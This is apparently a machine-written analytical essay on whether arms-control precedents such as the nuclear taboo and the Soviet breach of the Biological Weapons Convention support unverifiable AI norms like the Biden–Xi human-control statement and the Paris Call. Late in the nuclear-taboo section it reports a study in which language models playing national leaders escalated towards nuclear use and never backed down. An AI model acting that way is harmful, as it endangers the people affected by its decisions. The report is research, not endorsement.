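# Arms control precedents cited for and against unverifiable AI norms

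## The question the precedents are meant to answer

In arms control, states agree to limit which weapons they build, how many they keep, where they station them and whether they use them. Some limits are treaties with inspectors and counting rules. Others are looser, such as a sentence in a summit statement or a shared understanding that a certain weapon is off limits. Governments and companies have recently begun to adopt limits of this looser kind for artificial intelligence, and outsiders cannot tell whether the parties comply with many of them. AI's record is too short to show whether such promises do any good, so writers on AI governance argue from older weapons. The cases they cite most are the nuclear taboo (the sense that using nuclear weapons is unthinkable), the Biological Weapons Convention, the norm against chemical weapons and the Outer Space Treaty.

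The looser form is partly a response to how hard arms control treaties in general have become to agree on. New START, the last treaty capping US and Russian strategic nuclear forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement, and the review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) ended without consensus that May. The University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House, in *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026), doubts that the Cold War model will fit a world of three nuclear peers. It sees more promise where AI and nuclear weapons overlap, because worry about AI has already produced some modest cooperation.

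### Terms

Verification means gathering and judging evidence on whether a party is keeping an agreement. Inspectors can do it on site. States can also do some of it without entering another state's territory, using their own satellites and sensors, which are known as national technical means.

A binding agreement creates a legal obligation, while a non-binding norm is a shared standard of conduct that creates none, though a government that breaks it may still face consequences. Whether a norm is binding is separate from whether anyone can verify it, though writers on AI often conflate the two. A norm is unverifiable if other parties could not reliably detect a breach with the access they have. Verifiability is a matter of degree and can change over time, since secrets leak and satellites improve.

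What a norm forbids also affects how easily others can check compliance. Others can often see when a state breaks a use norm by using a weapon, but a state can secretly break a possession ban by developing, making or keeping one.

### Does an unchecked norm bind only the honest?

Suppose two rival states each promise to keep AI out of some military task. Each would rather that both kept the promise than that both broke it, but each would be worst off if it alone kept it. If neither can see what the other does, neither can punish a breach or respond in kind. Sceptics conclude that a state that keeps its word will be at a disadvantage to one that doesn't. They can add that the promise may do harm by making the honest state less vigilant, and that it binds open countries more tightly, because a secret programme is harder to hide from a free press and an inquisitive legislature.

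Defenders of such norms reply that fear of detection is only one reason for restraint. What a norm forbids may have little military use, and officers and scientists may refuse to work on it. A government may also think it a bad idea in itself. It is hard to see, for example, what any leader gains by letting software launch nuclear weapons. A written norm also gives officials who object to a programme something to cite when they argue with their superiors.

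A rough inequality shows where the two sides part. Let *g* be what a state expects to gain from a breach, *p* the chance that others detect it, *c* the cost they would then impose, and *s* the cost that the state bears whether or not anyone finds out, including shame, internal dissent and the risk of accidents. The state has reason to comply when

*s* + *p* × *c* ≥ *g*.

Verification works by raising *p*. If the gain from cheating is 10 and the penalty is 50, an even chance of detection makes the expected penalty 25, and the state complies even if *s* is zero. With a 2% chance, the expected penalty is 1, and *s* has to supply the other 9. Sceptics think that *s* is small when *g* is large. Defenders think that *s* can be large, or that *g* is often smaller than it looks. *g* also rises when a state suspects its rival of cheating, so a norm that both sides wanted can collapse even if neither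 has evidence of cheating. Nobody can measure these quantities directly, but the precedents can give some idea of how large *s* and *g* have been in practice.

### Why AI is hard to check

A trained AI model is a file of numbers, called weights. Anyone who has the file can copy it, carry it on ordinary drives and run it in any building with suitable computers, and this need not produce any signal that a satellite could detect. The difference between a weapon that waits for a human's approval and one that does not may be a software setting, which a state could change after an inspection. To verify the setting, an inspector would have to read the code of a weapon or command system, which a military is very unlikely to show a rival. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) finds the same complaints across the literature: AI is software, it changes fast, its workings are opaque,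 its developers are scattered, and it is dual-use, meaning it has both civilian and military uses.

Hardware is easier to monitor than data or algorithms. Training the largest models takes great numbers of specialised chips, housed in data centres whose buildings, power lines and cooling plant show up in satellite images. Few firms can make the chips. Sastry and colleagues (2024), whose work Hatz reviews, argue for governing AI through its chips because the hardware is tangible and its supply chain concentrated, unlike data or algorithms. They also note limits to the comparison with uranium. Chips are harder to detect because they are not radioactive, and controlling them matters less once others have a developer's model weights.

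How much satellite imagery helps to verify an AI norm depends on the norm. An image of a data centre shows that somebody is computing a great deal, but little about what they are computing. That could be a useful start for verifying a limit on the size of training runs. It is close to useless for verifying a promise about who decides to fire a missile, because software that helps with such a decision does not need a data centre to run.

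### Three current norms

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima on 16 November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Biden's national security adviser told reporters that the two countries had never made this statement before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The statement takes up one sentence of the American readout and does not define human control, so it is unclear whether an officer with two minutes to approve a machine's recommendation would count as human control. The readout provides for no exchange of information and no way to check compliance.

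A broader understanding followed in November 2026, when Donald Trump met Xi in Shenzhen. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this will work. Perry World House points out a weakness in such statements generally: governments have made no formal commitment to renounce machines that launch nuclear weapons by themselves, even though they find these relatively easy to disavow. The *g* in the inequality may be low here to begin with, in which case good behaviour would be weak evidence of the norm's power.

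The first signatories of the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, of 9 November 2026, included companies as well as states. Six states and ten companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not. A later list of signatories, in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and drops one company, Sakana AI.

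Signatory developers promise to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to build in ways of shutting a model down, including during training and internal use. Outsiders can see little of training or internal use, so much depends on the clause on outside testing, which the drafters qualified twice. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and then only "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". This wording allows a company that does not already let evaluators in to say that the risk did not warrant it, while a company that does can continue as before. The text is firmer elsewhere on compliance with national safety standards and on credible third-party evaluation, but it sets no shared risk limits, and the French group CeSIA said it lacks teeth.

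The published versions of the Paris Call differ on whether verification is among the aims. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) and the Dutch text both list verification among the areas that need urgent results. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) has the same list without it. The omission may just be a drafting slip, or the Canadian text may be an early version.

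The third example is not yet a norm. Seven countries, including Brazil and Austria, had proposed opening negotiations on rules for lethal autonomous weapons, which can pick and attack targets without a human. In Geneva on 21 November 2026, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons instead decided to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, with no commitment that it will bind anyone, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The convention works by consensus, so any one country can block a text.

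*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) traces how the wording of a proposal changed up to the last night of the talks. Løvold writes for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, so the account is not neutral, but it is specific. A proposal for a binding protocol had clear majority support early in the week. By about two on Saturday morning, it had shrunk to an offer to "negotiate" an "instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", with its legal force undecided. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were gone by half past three. Verification was barely an issue, because states were still arguing over whether to have a rule. Any future rule on human control will still be hard to verify, because a drone strike looks much the same from outside whether a person or a program chose the target.

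### Sorting the cases

Two questions separate the historical cases from one another and from the Biden–Xi statement.

| Case | Legally binding? | Can others see a breach? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear taboo | No | Yes: a nuclear attack is unmistakable |
| Biological Weapons Convention (1972) | Yes | Rarely: a weapons laboratory can pass for a civilian one |
| Chemical weapons norm (treaties of 1925 and 1993) | Yes | Use, often; hidden stocks, much less so |
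| Outer Space Treaty (1967) | Yes | In part: launches are visible, a satellite's contents are not |
| Biden–Xi statement (2024) | No | Hardly: a launch is visible, but not who or what decided on it |

The entries are rough. For instance, a 2017 treaty prohibits the use of nuclear weapons, but none of the nuclear-armed states has joined it, so the taboo is not law for them.

The Biden–Xi statement is both non-binding and unverifiable. None of the four historical cases is clearly both, so each supports only part of an argument about such norms. The nuclear taboo is evidence that states can hold back without a legal duty, but the whole world would know of a breach within hours. The Biological Weapons Convention, which the Soviet Union broke through a secret programme called Biopreparat, is evidence that a legal duty without verification can fail.

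The comparison somewhat favours the sceptics. Legal force should, if anything, have helped the biological convention, so its failure applies fairly well to promises without such force. Visibility probably helped the nuclear taboo, so its success applies less well to unverifiable norms. But one large breach does not show that other parties cheated too, and undetected breaches do not appear in the historical record. An unverifiable norm that held could therefore look identical to one that failed unnoticed, which may be why writers cite cases that fit imperfectly.

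### What researchers have done with the nuclear analogy

Of these comparisons, only the nuclear one has something close to a full count of the works that make it. Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, searched two large citation databases, a preprint server and the open web for English-language work that paired AI with terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation", then followed up reference lists. The 43 works Hatz included were mainly about AI risk or governance and drew explicitly on the nuclear domain. Hatz excluded works that discussed the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory, works that made no recommendations, and works arguing that existing law should expand to cover AI weapons.

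They fall into four problem areas: the early years of a transformative technology, security strategy between rivals, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Hatz finds that in all four, authors' arguments rarely depend on the two technologies being alike. Some authors borrow concepts, as when Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) rework mutual assured destruction into a theory of states deterring one another's bids for AI dominance. Others look for warnings, and still others cite the bold proposals of the 1940s to make bold proposals for AI sound less outlandish.

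The studies often disagree. Grace (2015) judges that the physicist Leó Szilárd's efforts to keep fission research secret had limited or ambiguous success. Ord (2022) points to the Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project and concludes that nobody should put off AI safety work in the hope of keeping a lead secret. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) think secrecy can itself do harm by damaging deliberation and trust. The studies also disagree about the Baruch Plan, the American proposal of 1946 to place dangerous nuclear activities under an international body. Boudreaux and colleagues (2025) treat its rejection as a warning against schemes that lock in one country's lead, while Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024) want to revive its idea of international control. Many authors take the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN-linked nuclear inspectorate, as a model for AI, though most who analyse the idea also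 stress how badly it fits.

The split is sharper on verification. Most authors who discuss it stress how hard AI software is to verify. Baker (2023) argues that the difficulty could shrink to a level that nuclear arms control has handled before, if states focus on chips and develop the methods in advance. Hickey (2024) draws a related lesson from the treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles, which is that making permitted and restricted systems easier to tell apart makes later verification possible. Both arguments concern what states could build and help little with a promise already made about software already in use.

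Hatz's conclusion that the analogy is useful should be discounted somewhat. The selection rules favour authors who found something in nuclear history worth recommending, and would tend to exclude a critic who found nothing. Several of the reviewed authors are themselves wary. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the nuclear age happened only once, and Ord notes that history doesn't directly show what would otherwise have happened. The review covers biological and chemical weapons only where a work on nuclear lessons includes them.

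Hatz reports little about promises that nobody can check. Where formal verification looks intractable, Hatz finds authors turning to norms, transparency and confidence-building measures, and communities of experts, citing Geist (2016), Black and colleagues (2024), and Matthijs Maas's 2019 article on arms control for military AI.

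## Stigma: the nuclear taboo and Maas's 2019 study

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945. The usual explanation is deterrence, since a government that fires first expects the other side to fire back. The political scientist Nina Tannenwald, who wrote the standard account of the "nuclear taboo", argues that deterrence does not fully explain the record of non-use. If it did, the nuclear case would be no evidence for the power of norms.

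Tannenwald's 2007 book *The Nuclear Taboo* starts from wars that deterrence explains poorly. The United States had a nuclear monopoly or an overwhelming lead for about ten years after 1945, yet it did not use nuclear weapons in the Korean War. It did not use them in Vietnam or against Iraq in 1991 either, although neither enemy could have retaliated in kind. Britain did not use them in the Falklands, and the Soviet Union did not use them to avoid defeat in Afghanistan. Fear of nuclear weapons also did not stop China, North Vietnam, Argentina and Iraq from attacking the forces of nuclear-armed states. Tannenwald suggests that the attackers' leaders may have counted on the stigma to protect them.

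Tannenwald (2005), in *Stigmatizing the Bomb*, defines the taboo as a de facto prohibition on using nuclear weapons first. It is the belief that first use would be wrong, not just the fact that nobody has done it. She claims only that there would probably have been more use without the taboo, not that the taboo explains most of the non-use.

### How the stigma grew

The atomic bomb carried little stigma at first. About 86% of Americans surveyed shortly after the war approved of the atomic bombings. The air force saw the bomb as a bigger version of what it had already dropped on cities. Some officials worried about comparisons with poison gas, and the War Department played down reports of radiation sickness partly for that reason.

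Tannenwald traces how the bomb came to be treated as a separate kind of weapon. In 1946 President Truman gave custody of it to a civilian commission instead of the military and reserved the decision to use it for the president. In 1948 a United Nations commission defined "weapons of mass destruction" to include atomic, chemical and biological weapons. Public revulsion at the bomb then grew through a mass movement. A communist-led petition to ban the bomb gathered 500 million signatures in 1950, and a broader movement spread after the American hydrogen bomb test of 1954, when people learned that fallout was getting into their milk. By the mid-1950s polls showed American opinion moving towards a majority against first use.

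The Soviet Union encouraged a norm against nuclear use because it had the larger conventional army, so the norm would restrict it less than it restricted NATO. Tannenwald accepts that power politics played a part, but she thinks Soviet propaganda would have been much easier to dismiss if Western activists and poorer countries had not already agreed with it.

The American government tried and failed to stop the norm from forming. In October 1953 Secretary of State John Foster Dulles told the National Security Council that the administration must "remove the taboo from the use of these weapons". That month the administration adopted a policy of treating nuclear weapons as available like other munitions, and Dulles spent years arguing in public that small ones were ordinary weapons. But by 1957 he had concluded that world opinion would not accept nuclear use in local wars, and in 1958 President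 Eisenhower told advisers that the new thermonuclear weapons were less powerful than world opinion. This is probably Tannenwald's best evidence. These men did not share the taboo and wanted to be rid of it, so they were hardly posturing when they complained in private that it constrained them.

In the 1960s officials began to share the belief. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations fitted electronic locks to prevent unauthorised launches and looked for conventional alternatives. The United States formally accepted a nuclear-free zone in Latin America in 1967, and in 1978 it promised not to use nuclear weapons against non-nuclear members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Each crisis that passed without nuclear use also made the next use harder to justify. The process took about twenty years, and for most of that time the pressure came from people and states without nuclear weapons. The Biden–Xi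 statement on human control instead began with the leaders of two nuclear-armed states agreeing to a single sentence.

### Vietnam

Tannenwald's 1999 article, also called *The Nuclear Taboo*, examines four American decisions about whether to use nuclear weapons. Vietnam is the most useful case here because two administrations chose not to use them for different reasons.

Some soldiers did see a use for nuclear weapons. In early 1968, when North Vietnamese forces besieged the marine base at Khe Sanh, General William Westmoreland set up a secret group to study nuclear options. Officials in Washington shut the group down because they feared a leak. Westmoreland later wrote that using a few small nuclear weapons, or even threatening to, might have ended the war quickly.

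Senior civilians would not consider using nuclear weapons in Vietnam. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, said afterwards that he had privately advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson never to use nuclear weapons first, and that they had agreed. This contradicted official policy, which threatened first use in Europe. In 1965 Samuel Cohen, a weapons physicist, briefed State Department planners on hypothetical weapons in which a nuclear explosion would drive metal projectiles at a target, with purely conventional effects on the ground. In one version the explosion would take place in the United States. The planners remained unanimously opposed. They objected to setting off any nuclear explosive in war, and concern about casualties or fallout in Vietnam cannot easily explain that.

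Tannenwald concludes that Richard Nixon did not think using nuclear weapons was wrong, but was held back by other people's abhorrence of it. In 1969 Henry Kissinger and a few aides drew up Operation Duck Hook, a plan for a massive assault on North Vietnam that may have included nuclear strikes on mountain passes along its supply route. An even more secret study considered using nuclear weapons on the railway lines from China. Nixon kept the planning from his own secretaries of state and defence for a time, then cancelled the operation after huge protests against the war that October. Tannenwald adds that if he could have used nuclear weapons in secret, as he secretly bombed Cambodia, there is little reason to think he would have refrained.

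That remark matters for unverifiable norms. In the inequality introduced earlier, Robert McNamara had a large *s*, meaning he would have refused even if nobody could ever find out. Nixon's *s* was close to zero, and he was restrained by *p* × *c*, with *p* near certainty. An unverifiable AI norm might still bind an official like McNamara, but it would do little to restrain a president like Nixon. Even Nixon, though, could not plan entirely alone. Two scientists consulted on the targeting objected on military and moral grounds, and the two cabinet secretaries argued against the operation once they heard of it. Some of *s* therefore comes from the people a leader needs to carry out a breach.

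The evidence on Nixon is weaker than that on Eisenhower. Nixon said in 1985 that he had considered using nuclear weapons four times, but Kissinger denied that the government had ever considered it in a concrete crisis. Tannenwald warns that the memoirs of the period are unusually selective.

### Prudence or taboo?

A sceptic can explain much of this history without a taboo. North Vietnam had no nuclear weapons, but its allies had them or soon would. In 1965 the diplomat George Ball warned President Johnson that nuclear strikes on China would create almost irresistible pressure for the Soviet Union to intervene, which is deterrence by a third party. The same memorandum warned that the world would accuse the United States of being willing to use nuclear weapons only against non-white people, which is closer to the taboo Tannenwald describes. Historians cannot say how much each reason mattered.

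Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, prefers the term "tradition" of non-use, which he sees as resting on prudence and fear of setting a precedent. A tradition should collapse once somebody breaks it, whereas a taboo can survive a violation. Nobody has broken the norm against nuclear use, so this prediction remains untested. Tannenwald replies that leaders talked about a taboo and felt an obligation, and that prudence alone would not have led them to do so.

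The objection that nuclear weapons were not militarily needed is harder to answer. In the 1991 Gulf War the United States ruled them out early. Colin Powell, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recalled telling the defence secretary not even to think about them. But American conventional forces were strong enough to win without them. Tannenwald concedes this but replies that the United States had good conventional alternatives partly because the stigma had led it to seek them. Her reply has some plausibility, given what Kennedy's advisers did, but it makes her theory hard to refute, because a lack of need would then count as an effect of the taboo. The Gulf War is better read as a case in which *g* was small, and as weak evidence about *s*.

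### The Iran survey

Researchers have since tried to separate these explanations by experiment. According to *Nuclear Shibboleths*, an article on the reasons for nuclear non-use, scholars have recently innovated more in their methods than in their theories, using survey experiments, wargames and virtual reality.

The best-known challenge to the taboo from this work is Sagan and Valentino's *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). In July 2015 they gave a representative sample of Americans an invented news story meant to recreate the choice of 1945. As Stanford News' *Public opinion unlikely to curb a U.S. president's use of nuclear weapons* (2017) describes it, Iran attacks a US warship in the Persian Gulf after American sanctions, and Congress declares war. The president can send troops to march on Tehran, which would kill about 20,000 Americans, or bomb an Iranian city to shock the government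 into surrender. The bombing came in three versions: a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians, a nuclear strike that would kill two million, and a conventional attack that would kill 100,000.

Respondents said which option they preferred and whether they would approve if the president chose the bombing. War on the Rocks reports that they preferred the bombing to the invasion in both versions with 100,000 deaths. In the version with two million deaths, or a hundred Iranian civilians for each American soldier, almost half still preferred the nuclear strike and 59% would have approved of it afterwards, according to Washington Monthly's *Nuclear Testing*. The National Interest's *Americans Support Use of Nuclear Weapons If It Saves Lives* reports that approval of the nuclear strike was just over 59% whether it killed 100,000 people or two million. Support was higher among Republicans,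 older people and supporters of the death penalty, and no lower among women than men.

Sagan and Valentino conclude that most Americans have not internalised the taboo, and that public opinion is unlikely to restrain a president in wartime. They call their survey a conservative test because a questionnaire cannot reproduce the urgency of a real war. Earlier polls had suggested that American opinion had changed greatly, with only 46% in 2015 still thinking the bombing of Japan had been right. But respondents to those polls did not have to weigh Japanese lives against American ones.

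The results are consistent with a nuclear taboo, since more respondents approved of the conventional attack than of the nuclear strikes, including the one with the same death toll. Some aversion to the weapon itself therefore remains. The survey also measured private opinions, whereas Eisenhower and Nixon worried about organised opinion. Respondents read the story without any marches, hostile allies or resigning officials to influence them. The survey covered only the American public, while Tannenwald's account also relies on foreign opinion and leaders' own convictions. A column carried by Iran Daily cites a later replication, by the columnist and Alex Montgomery, as a reason to think mass civilian harm in Iran would trouble Americans after all.

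Even so, the survey counts against relying on public shame. If most Americans would approve of a nuclear first strike that saved 20,000 soldiers, they are unlikely to punish a president who let software choose targets to save soldiers.

Tannenwald has never described the taboo as secure. In 2005 she thought it was probably not universal, noted that Russia had lowered its threshold for nuclear use in 2000, and doubted that it would mean anything to terrorists. She expected it to weaken if more states acquired the bomb, if nuclear powers relied on nuclear threats, or if they built small nuclear weapons that blurred the line with conventional ones. In her 2007 book she still called it "not (yet) a fully robust prohibition".

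### Maas's three lessons

Matthijs Maas, a scholar of law and technology, applied nuclear history to military AI in two works. Maas (2018), in *Two Lessons from Nuclear Arms Control*, set out to rebut two common assumptions: that AI arms races are inevitable, and that states will ignore calls for governance that go against their interests. Maas (2019), in *How viable is international arms control for military artificial intelligence?*, kept both arguments and added a warning about accidents. It draws three lessons:

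- Norms that states build into institutions can slow or counter the spread of a weapon.
- Organised "epistemic communities", meaning networks of experts whose shared knowledge shapes what governments want, can bring about arms control.
- Many military uses of AI will remain prone to "normal accidents", so assurances of "meaningful human control" are largely inadequate.

Maas acknowledges "key differences" between the technologies. He studies arms control for military AI in general, not whether a norm can work when nobody can check compliance, and some of his lessons are more relevant to that question than others.

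Nuclear history supports the lesson about norms fairly well. Sweden and Switzerland once assumed that they would acquire nuclear weapons as the latest military technology, and by Tannenwald's account nobody there thinks so now. But the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which did the most to entrench this change in expectations, came with inspections. Its record therefore shows what a norm can do when others can check compliance, not what a bare promise can do.

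The lesson about experts carries over better, because persuading a government does not require access to its rival's laboratories. In the 1950s scientists helped spread knowledge of fallout. Later the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency opposed the Atomic Energy Commission's plans for "peaceful" nuclear explosions in industry. The United States dropped the plans in 1974, partly because they interfered with arms control. Such experts can lower *g* by showing that a weapon is less useful than it looks, or raise *s* by showing that it endangers its owner, and neither effect depends on detection.

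If Maas is right about accidents, the Biden–Xi statement could fail even with perfect compliance. The sociologist Charles Perrow used "normal accident" for a failure to be expected in any system whose parts interact in complex ways and are so tightly coupled that trouble spreads before anyone can stop it. Such a failure can happen even when every operator does their job correctly. Nuclear forces are systems of this kind, and Tannenwald, citing Sagan's work on nuclear accidents, accepts that "sheer luck" played some part in non-use. An officer who must approve every launch may see only what a warning system displays, so a faulty display could start a war even if the state has kept its promise of human control. But a government that takes the risk of accidents seriously has a selfish reason to keep some tasks away from AI, whatever its rivals do.

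Human control may have a value that Maas's warning does not address, because software may not share the taboo that people hold. In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three language models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. All-out nuclear attack was rare, but Payne found that the taboo was no impediment to nuclear escalation. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw. These were games, and the models have since been superseded by newer ones that may behave differently. Still, a state that hands the launch decision to software cannot assume that the software will share the inhibition humans have shown for eighty years.

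### Carrying the taboo over to AI

Eoin McNamara's *Nuclear Arms Control Policies and Safety in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a briefing paper for the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, draws on both Tannenwald and Maas. It proposes that a global treaty could stigmatise the most dangerous uses of AI, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty did for nuclear weapons. McNamara acknowledges that AI is much easier to copy than a warhead and is used throughout society, so states would struggle to agree on which dangers to stigmatise. AI experts also have closer ties to commercial interests than the nuclear scientists did. McNamara suggests starting with narrow military matters such as autonomous weapons and targeted killing, but considered even that unlikely at the time. The Lima statement, which covered an even narrower matter, followed within a year.

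Eoin McNamara uses "nuclear taboo" to mean the stigma on governments that step outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and cites Tannenwald for it, but her taboo is against the first use of nuclear weapons. She says it does not forbid states to own nuclear weapons or prepare to use them, and it developed while arsenals grew to nearly 70,000 warheads. The taboo therefore offers little support for the idea that stigma alone can stop a state from building something.

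The briefing paper also recommends graduated reciprocation in tension reduction (GRIT), a Cold War idea in which one power takes a voluntary step and presses its rivals to match it. The paper suggests the European Union might go first. This could work for steps that others can observe, such as publishing a doctrine or closing a site. But if the step is a promise about the software inside a weapon, the first mover cannot tell whether its rivals have matched it.

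Critics of the comparison doubt that a stigma would form at all. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) compares AI with successful arms control on eight dimensions and finds AI the harder case, partly because leading in AI brings a country prestige, while nuclear, biological and chemical weapons bring it stigma. Vladimir Putin, for example, has praised Russia's AI industry by likening it to the Soviet nuclear programme. But nuclear weapons brought prestige too, and in some countries still do, yet using them became stigmatised. The objection is therefore strong against a norm on building advanced AI and weaker against a norm on one particular use, such as letting software launch missiles, since no government boasts about that.

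Dasdan's main evidence is the war in Ukraine, where both sides went from dozens of drones a month to thousands within two years, despite international talks on such weapons. This shows how quickly *g* can grow in a war. It is weaker evidence about norms, because neither side had promised to do without drones.

Other critics object to the nuclear analogy as a whole. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, notes that in the United States only the president can order a nuclear launch, whereas the head of an AI company can release a model and the harm comes later, from any number of users. Gibbons thinks the analogy does help in one respect, by drawing attention to how much power rests with single individuals. But the contrast is discouraging for a similar taboo on AI, because the nuclear taboo had to restrain only a handful of closely watched leaders.

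In a 2026 *Foreign Affairs* article that Gibbons quotes, nuclear policy specialists Ankit Panda and Christopher David LaRoche similarly argue that nothing in the nuclear world resembles the public release of a powerful capability that anyone can use and improve. In the podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (2026), they argue that governing AI at home is more urgent, and harder, than building international frameworks. Domestic governance would at least avoid part of the verification problem, because a government can give its regulators a legal right to inspect a company but not a rival's army.

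### A breach that everyone can see

Hatz found that most authors who draw on nuclear history do not need AI to resemble nuclear technology, but an argument from the taboo requires one similarity, which is that others would learn of a breach. Tannenwald calls a nuclear violation "a very public event" and contrasts it with child abuse, which people can hide. She thinks this publicity makes the nuclear taboo more fragile than some others, because a single use, seen by every government, could set a precedent.

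Secrecy might protect an AI norm from that danger. A government that secretly trained a forbidden system would set no precedent, and the norm could survive in public for years. But that government would also escape the outrage that stopped Nixon. Keeping track of chips, as Eoin McNamara recommends, would do little to expose a state that adapted an existing model for a forbidden purpose on computers it already owned.

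## Hidden cheating: the Biological Weapons Convention and Biopreparat

The Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history while it belonged to a treaty banning such weapons. Other governments had strong grounds to suspect the programme about ten years before they learned its full extent. Sceptics of unverifiable norms cite this case more than any other, though its details support their argument less clearly than they tend to assume.

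### A treaty without inspectors

Britain ended its own offensive programme in 1956 because it judged that biological weapons served no purpose alongside nuclear ones, and in 1968 it proposed a worldwide ban. Samore (2021) writes in *Bioweapons research is banned by an international treaty but nobody is checking* that the original plan would have required states to identify any facility that could make such weapons and let an international agency inspect it. Samore coordinated the American position on the treaty in the late 1990s.

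President Nixon ended the American offensive programme on 25 November 1969 and backed the British proposal for a treaty on biological weapons alone. The Soviet Union opposed such a treaty until 1971, according to Leitenberg's *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*. It then agreed on the condition that the treaty did not include inspections, and the United States and Britain dropped them so that it would join.

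Neither government thought it was giving up much, because both had already decided to do without these weapons and could threaten nuclear retaliation. Nixon reportedly told an aide that the United States would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. They assumed that *g*, the gain from a breach in the earlier inequality, was small for everyone, so a low chance of detection hardly mattered.

The convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Article I bans developing, producing, stockpiling or keeping biological agents and toxins "of types and in quantities that have no justification" for peaceful purposes, along with the means to deliver them. It does not list specific agents, and as the Lieber Institute's *Biological Weapons* (2026) explains, its wording covers agents that nobody has invented yet. But the wording also makes legality depend on purpose. A laboratory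 may grow anthrax to test a vaccine, so an inspector who found anthrax would still have to work out what it was for.

A state that suspects a breach can ask for consultations under Article V or complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI. The Soviet Union had a veto there, as Russia does now. Since 1987 members have also been expected to report each year on their laboratories and disease outbreaks, but these are self-reports. The convention's support unit has four staff and a budget of about $2.1 million, according to *The Next 50 Years* (2025), from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative.

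### The decision came before the signature

Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, places the Soviet decision to cheat between 1969 and 1971, before the Soviet Union signed the treaty rather than after, as is usually told. The official records remain secret, so this account relies largely on interviews with scientists who worked in the programme and on their memoirs.

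The Soviet biological weapons program dated from the 1920s, but by the late 1960s it was producing so little that the military reportedly considered closing it. Yuri Ovchinnikov, a biochemist with access to the party leadership, helped rescue it. He wanted money to help Soviet biology catch up with the West, after Stalin and Khrushchev had set it far back by supporting the agronomist Trofim Lysenko and suppressing modern genetics. He is supposed to have said that the Central Committee would not pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas says the quotation may be apocryphal, but most of the former weapons scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed agreed that Ovchinnikov was the driving force.

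A secret edict of 1971 ordered the creation of Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian pharmaceutical organisation. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) reports that it operated from 1973 to 1991 and employed more than 50,000 people. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, describes five military sites and a network of nearly 50 institutes and production plants that used Biopreparat, the Academy of Sciences and the agriculture and health ministries as cover. The programme tried to make bacteria and viruses deadlier and harder to treat, mass-produced anthrax, plague and smallpox, and prepared some agents for delivery by intercontinental missile.

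The Soviet Union had already decided to build a biological weapons programme, so the treaty's lack of inspections did not cause it to start one, but did allow it to join the treaty and keep the programme. If Washington and London had insisted on inspections, the Soviet Union would probably not have joined, and the programme might have gone ahead anyway.

Without inspections, the United States also could not prove its good faith. Journalists watched it destroy its weapons. In August 1972 a Soviet delegation under the health minister, Boris Petrovsky, toured former weapons buildings that were becoming cancer laboratories, and Petrovsky complained that the visit was superficial. Biopreparat scientists had to attend KGB briefings where officials told them that the Americans were still making such weapons. Zilinskas thinks intelligence chiefs must have known better, but others could not rule out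 a story that the work had moved to universities and private companies. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports Leitenberg and Zilinskas's view that Moscow seems to have increased anthrax production because it wrongly thought the United States was doing the same. A government that kept an unverifiable promise about AI could face the same disbelief, however open it tried to be.

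### Suspicion without proof

In April 1979, people in the city of Sverdlovsk began dying of anthrax. Staff at Compound 19, a military laboratory there, had removed a clogged exhaust filter without replacing it, and the machines then ran for several hours, according to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*. The Soviet count was 96 cases and 66 deaths, but the true figures are uncertain because the KGB reportedly destroyed most of the hospital records. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat.

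American satellites and listening posts had picked up signs of the accident, but analysts looked closely only after newspapers reported it. They then found that there had been roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19 and that the defence minister had visited the city, as Wampler and Blanton (2001) describe in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, a National Security Archive document collection.

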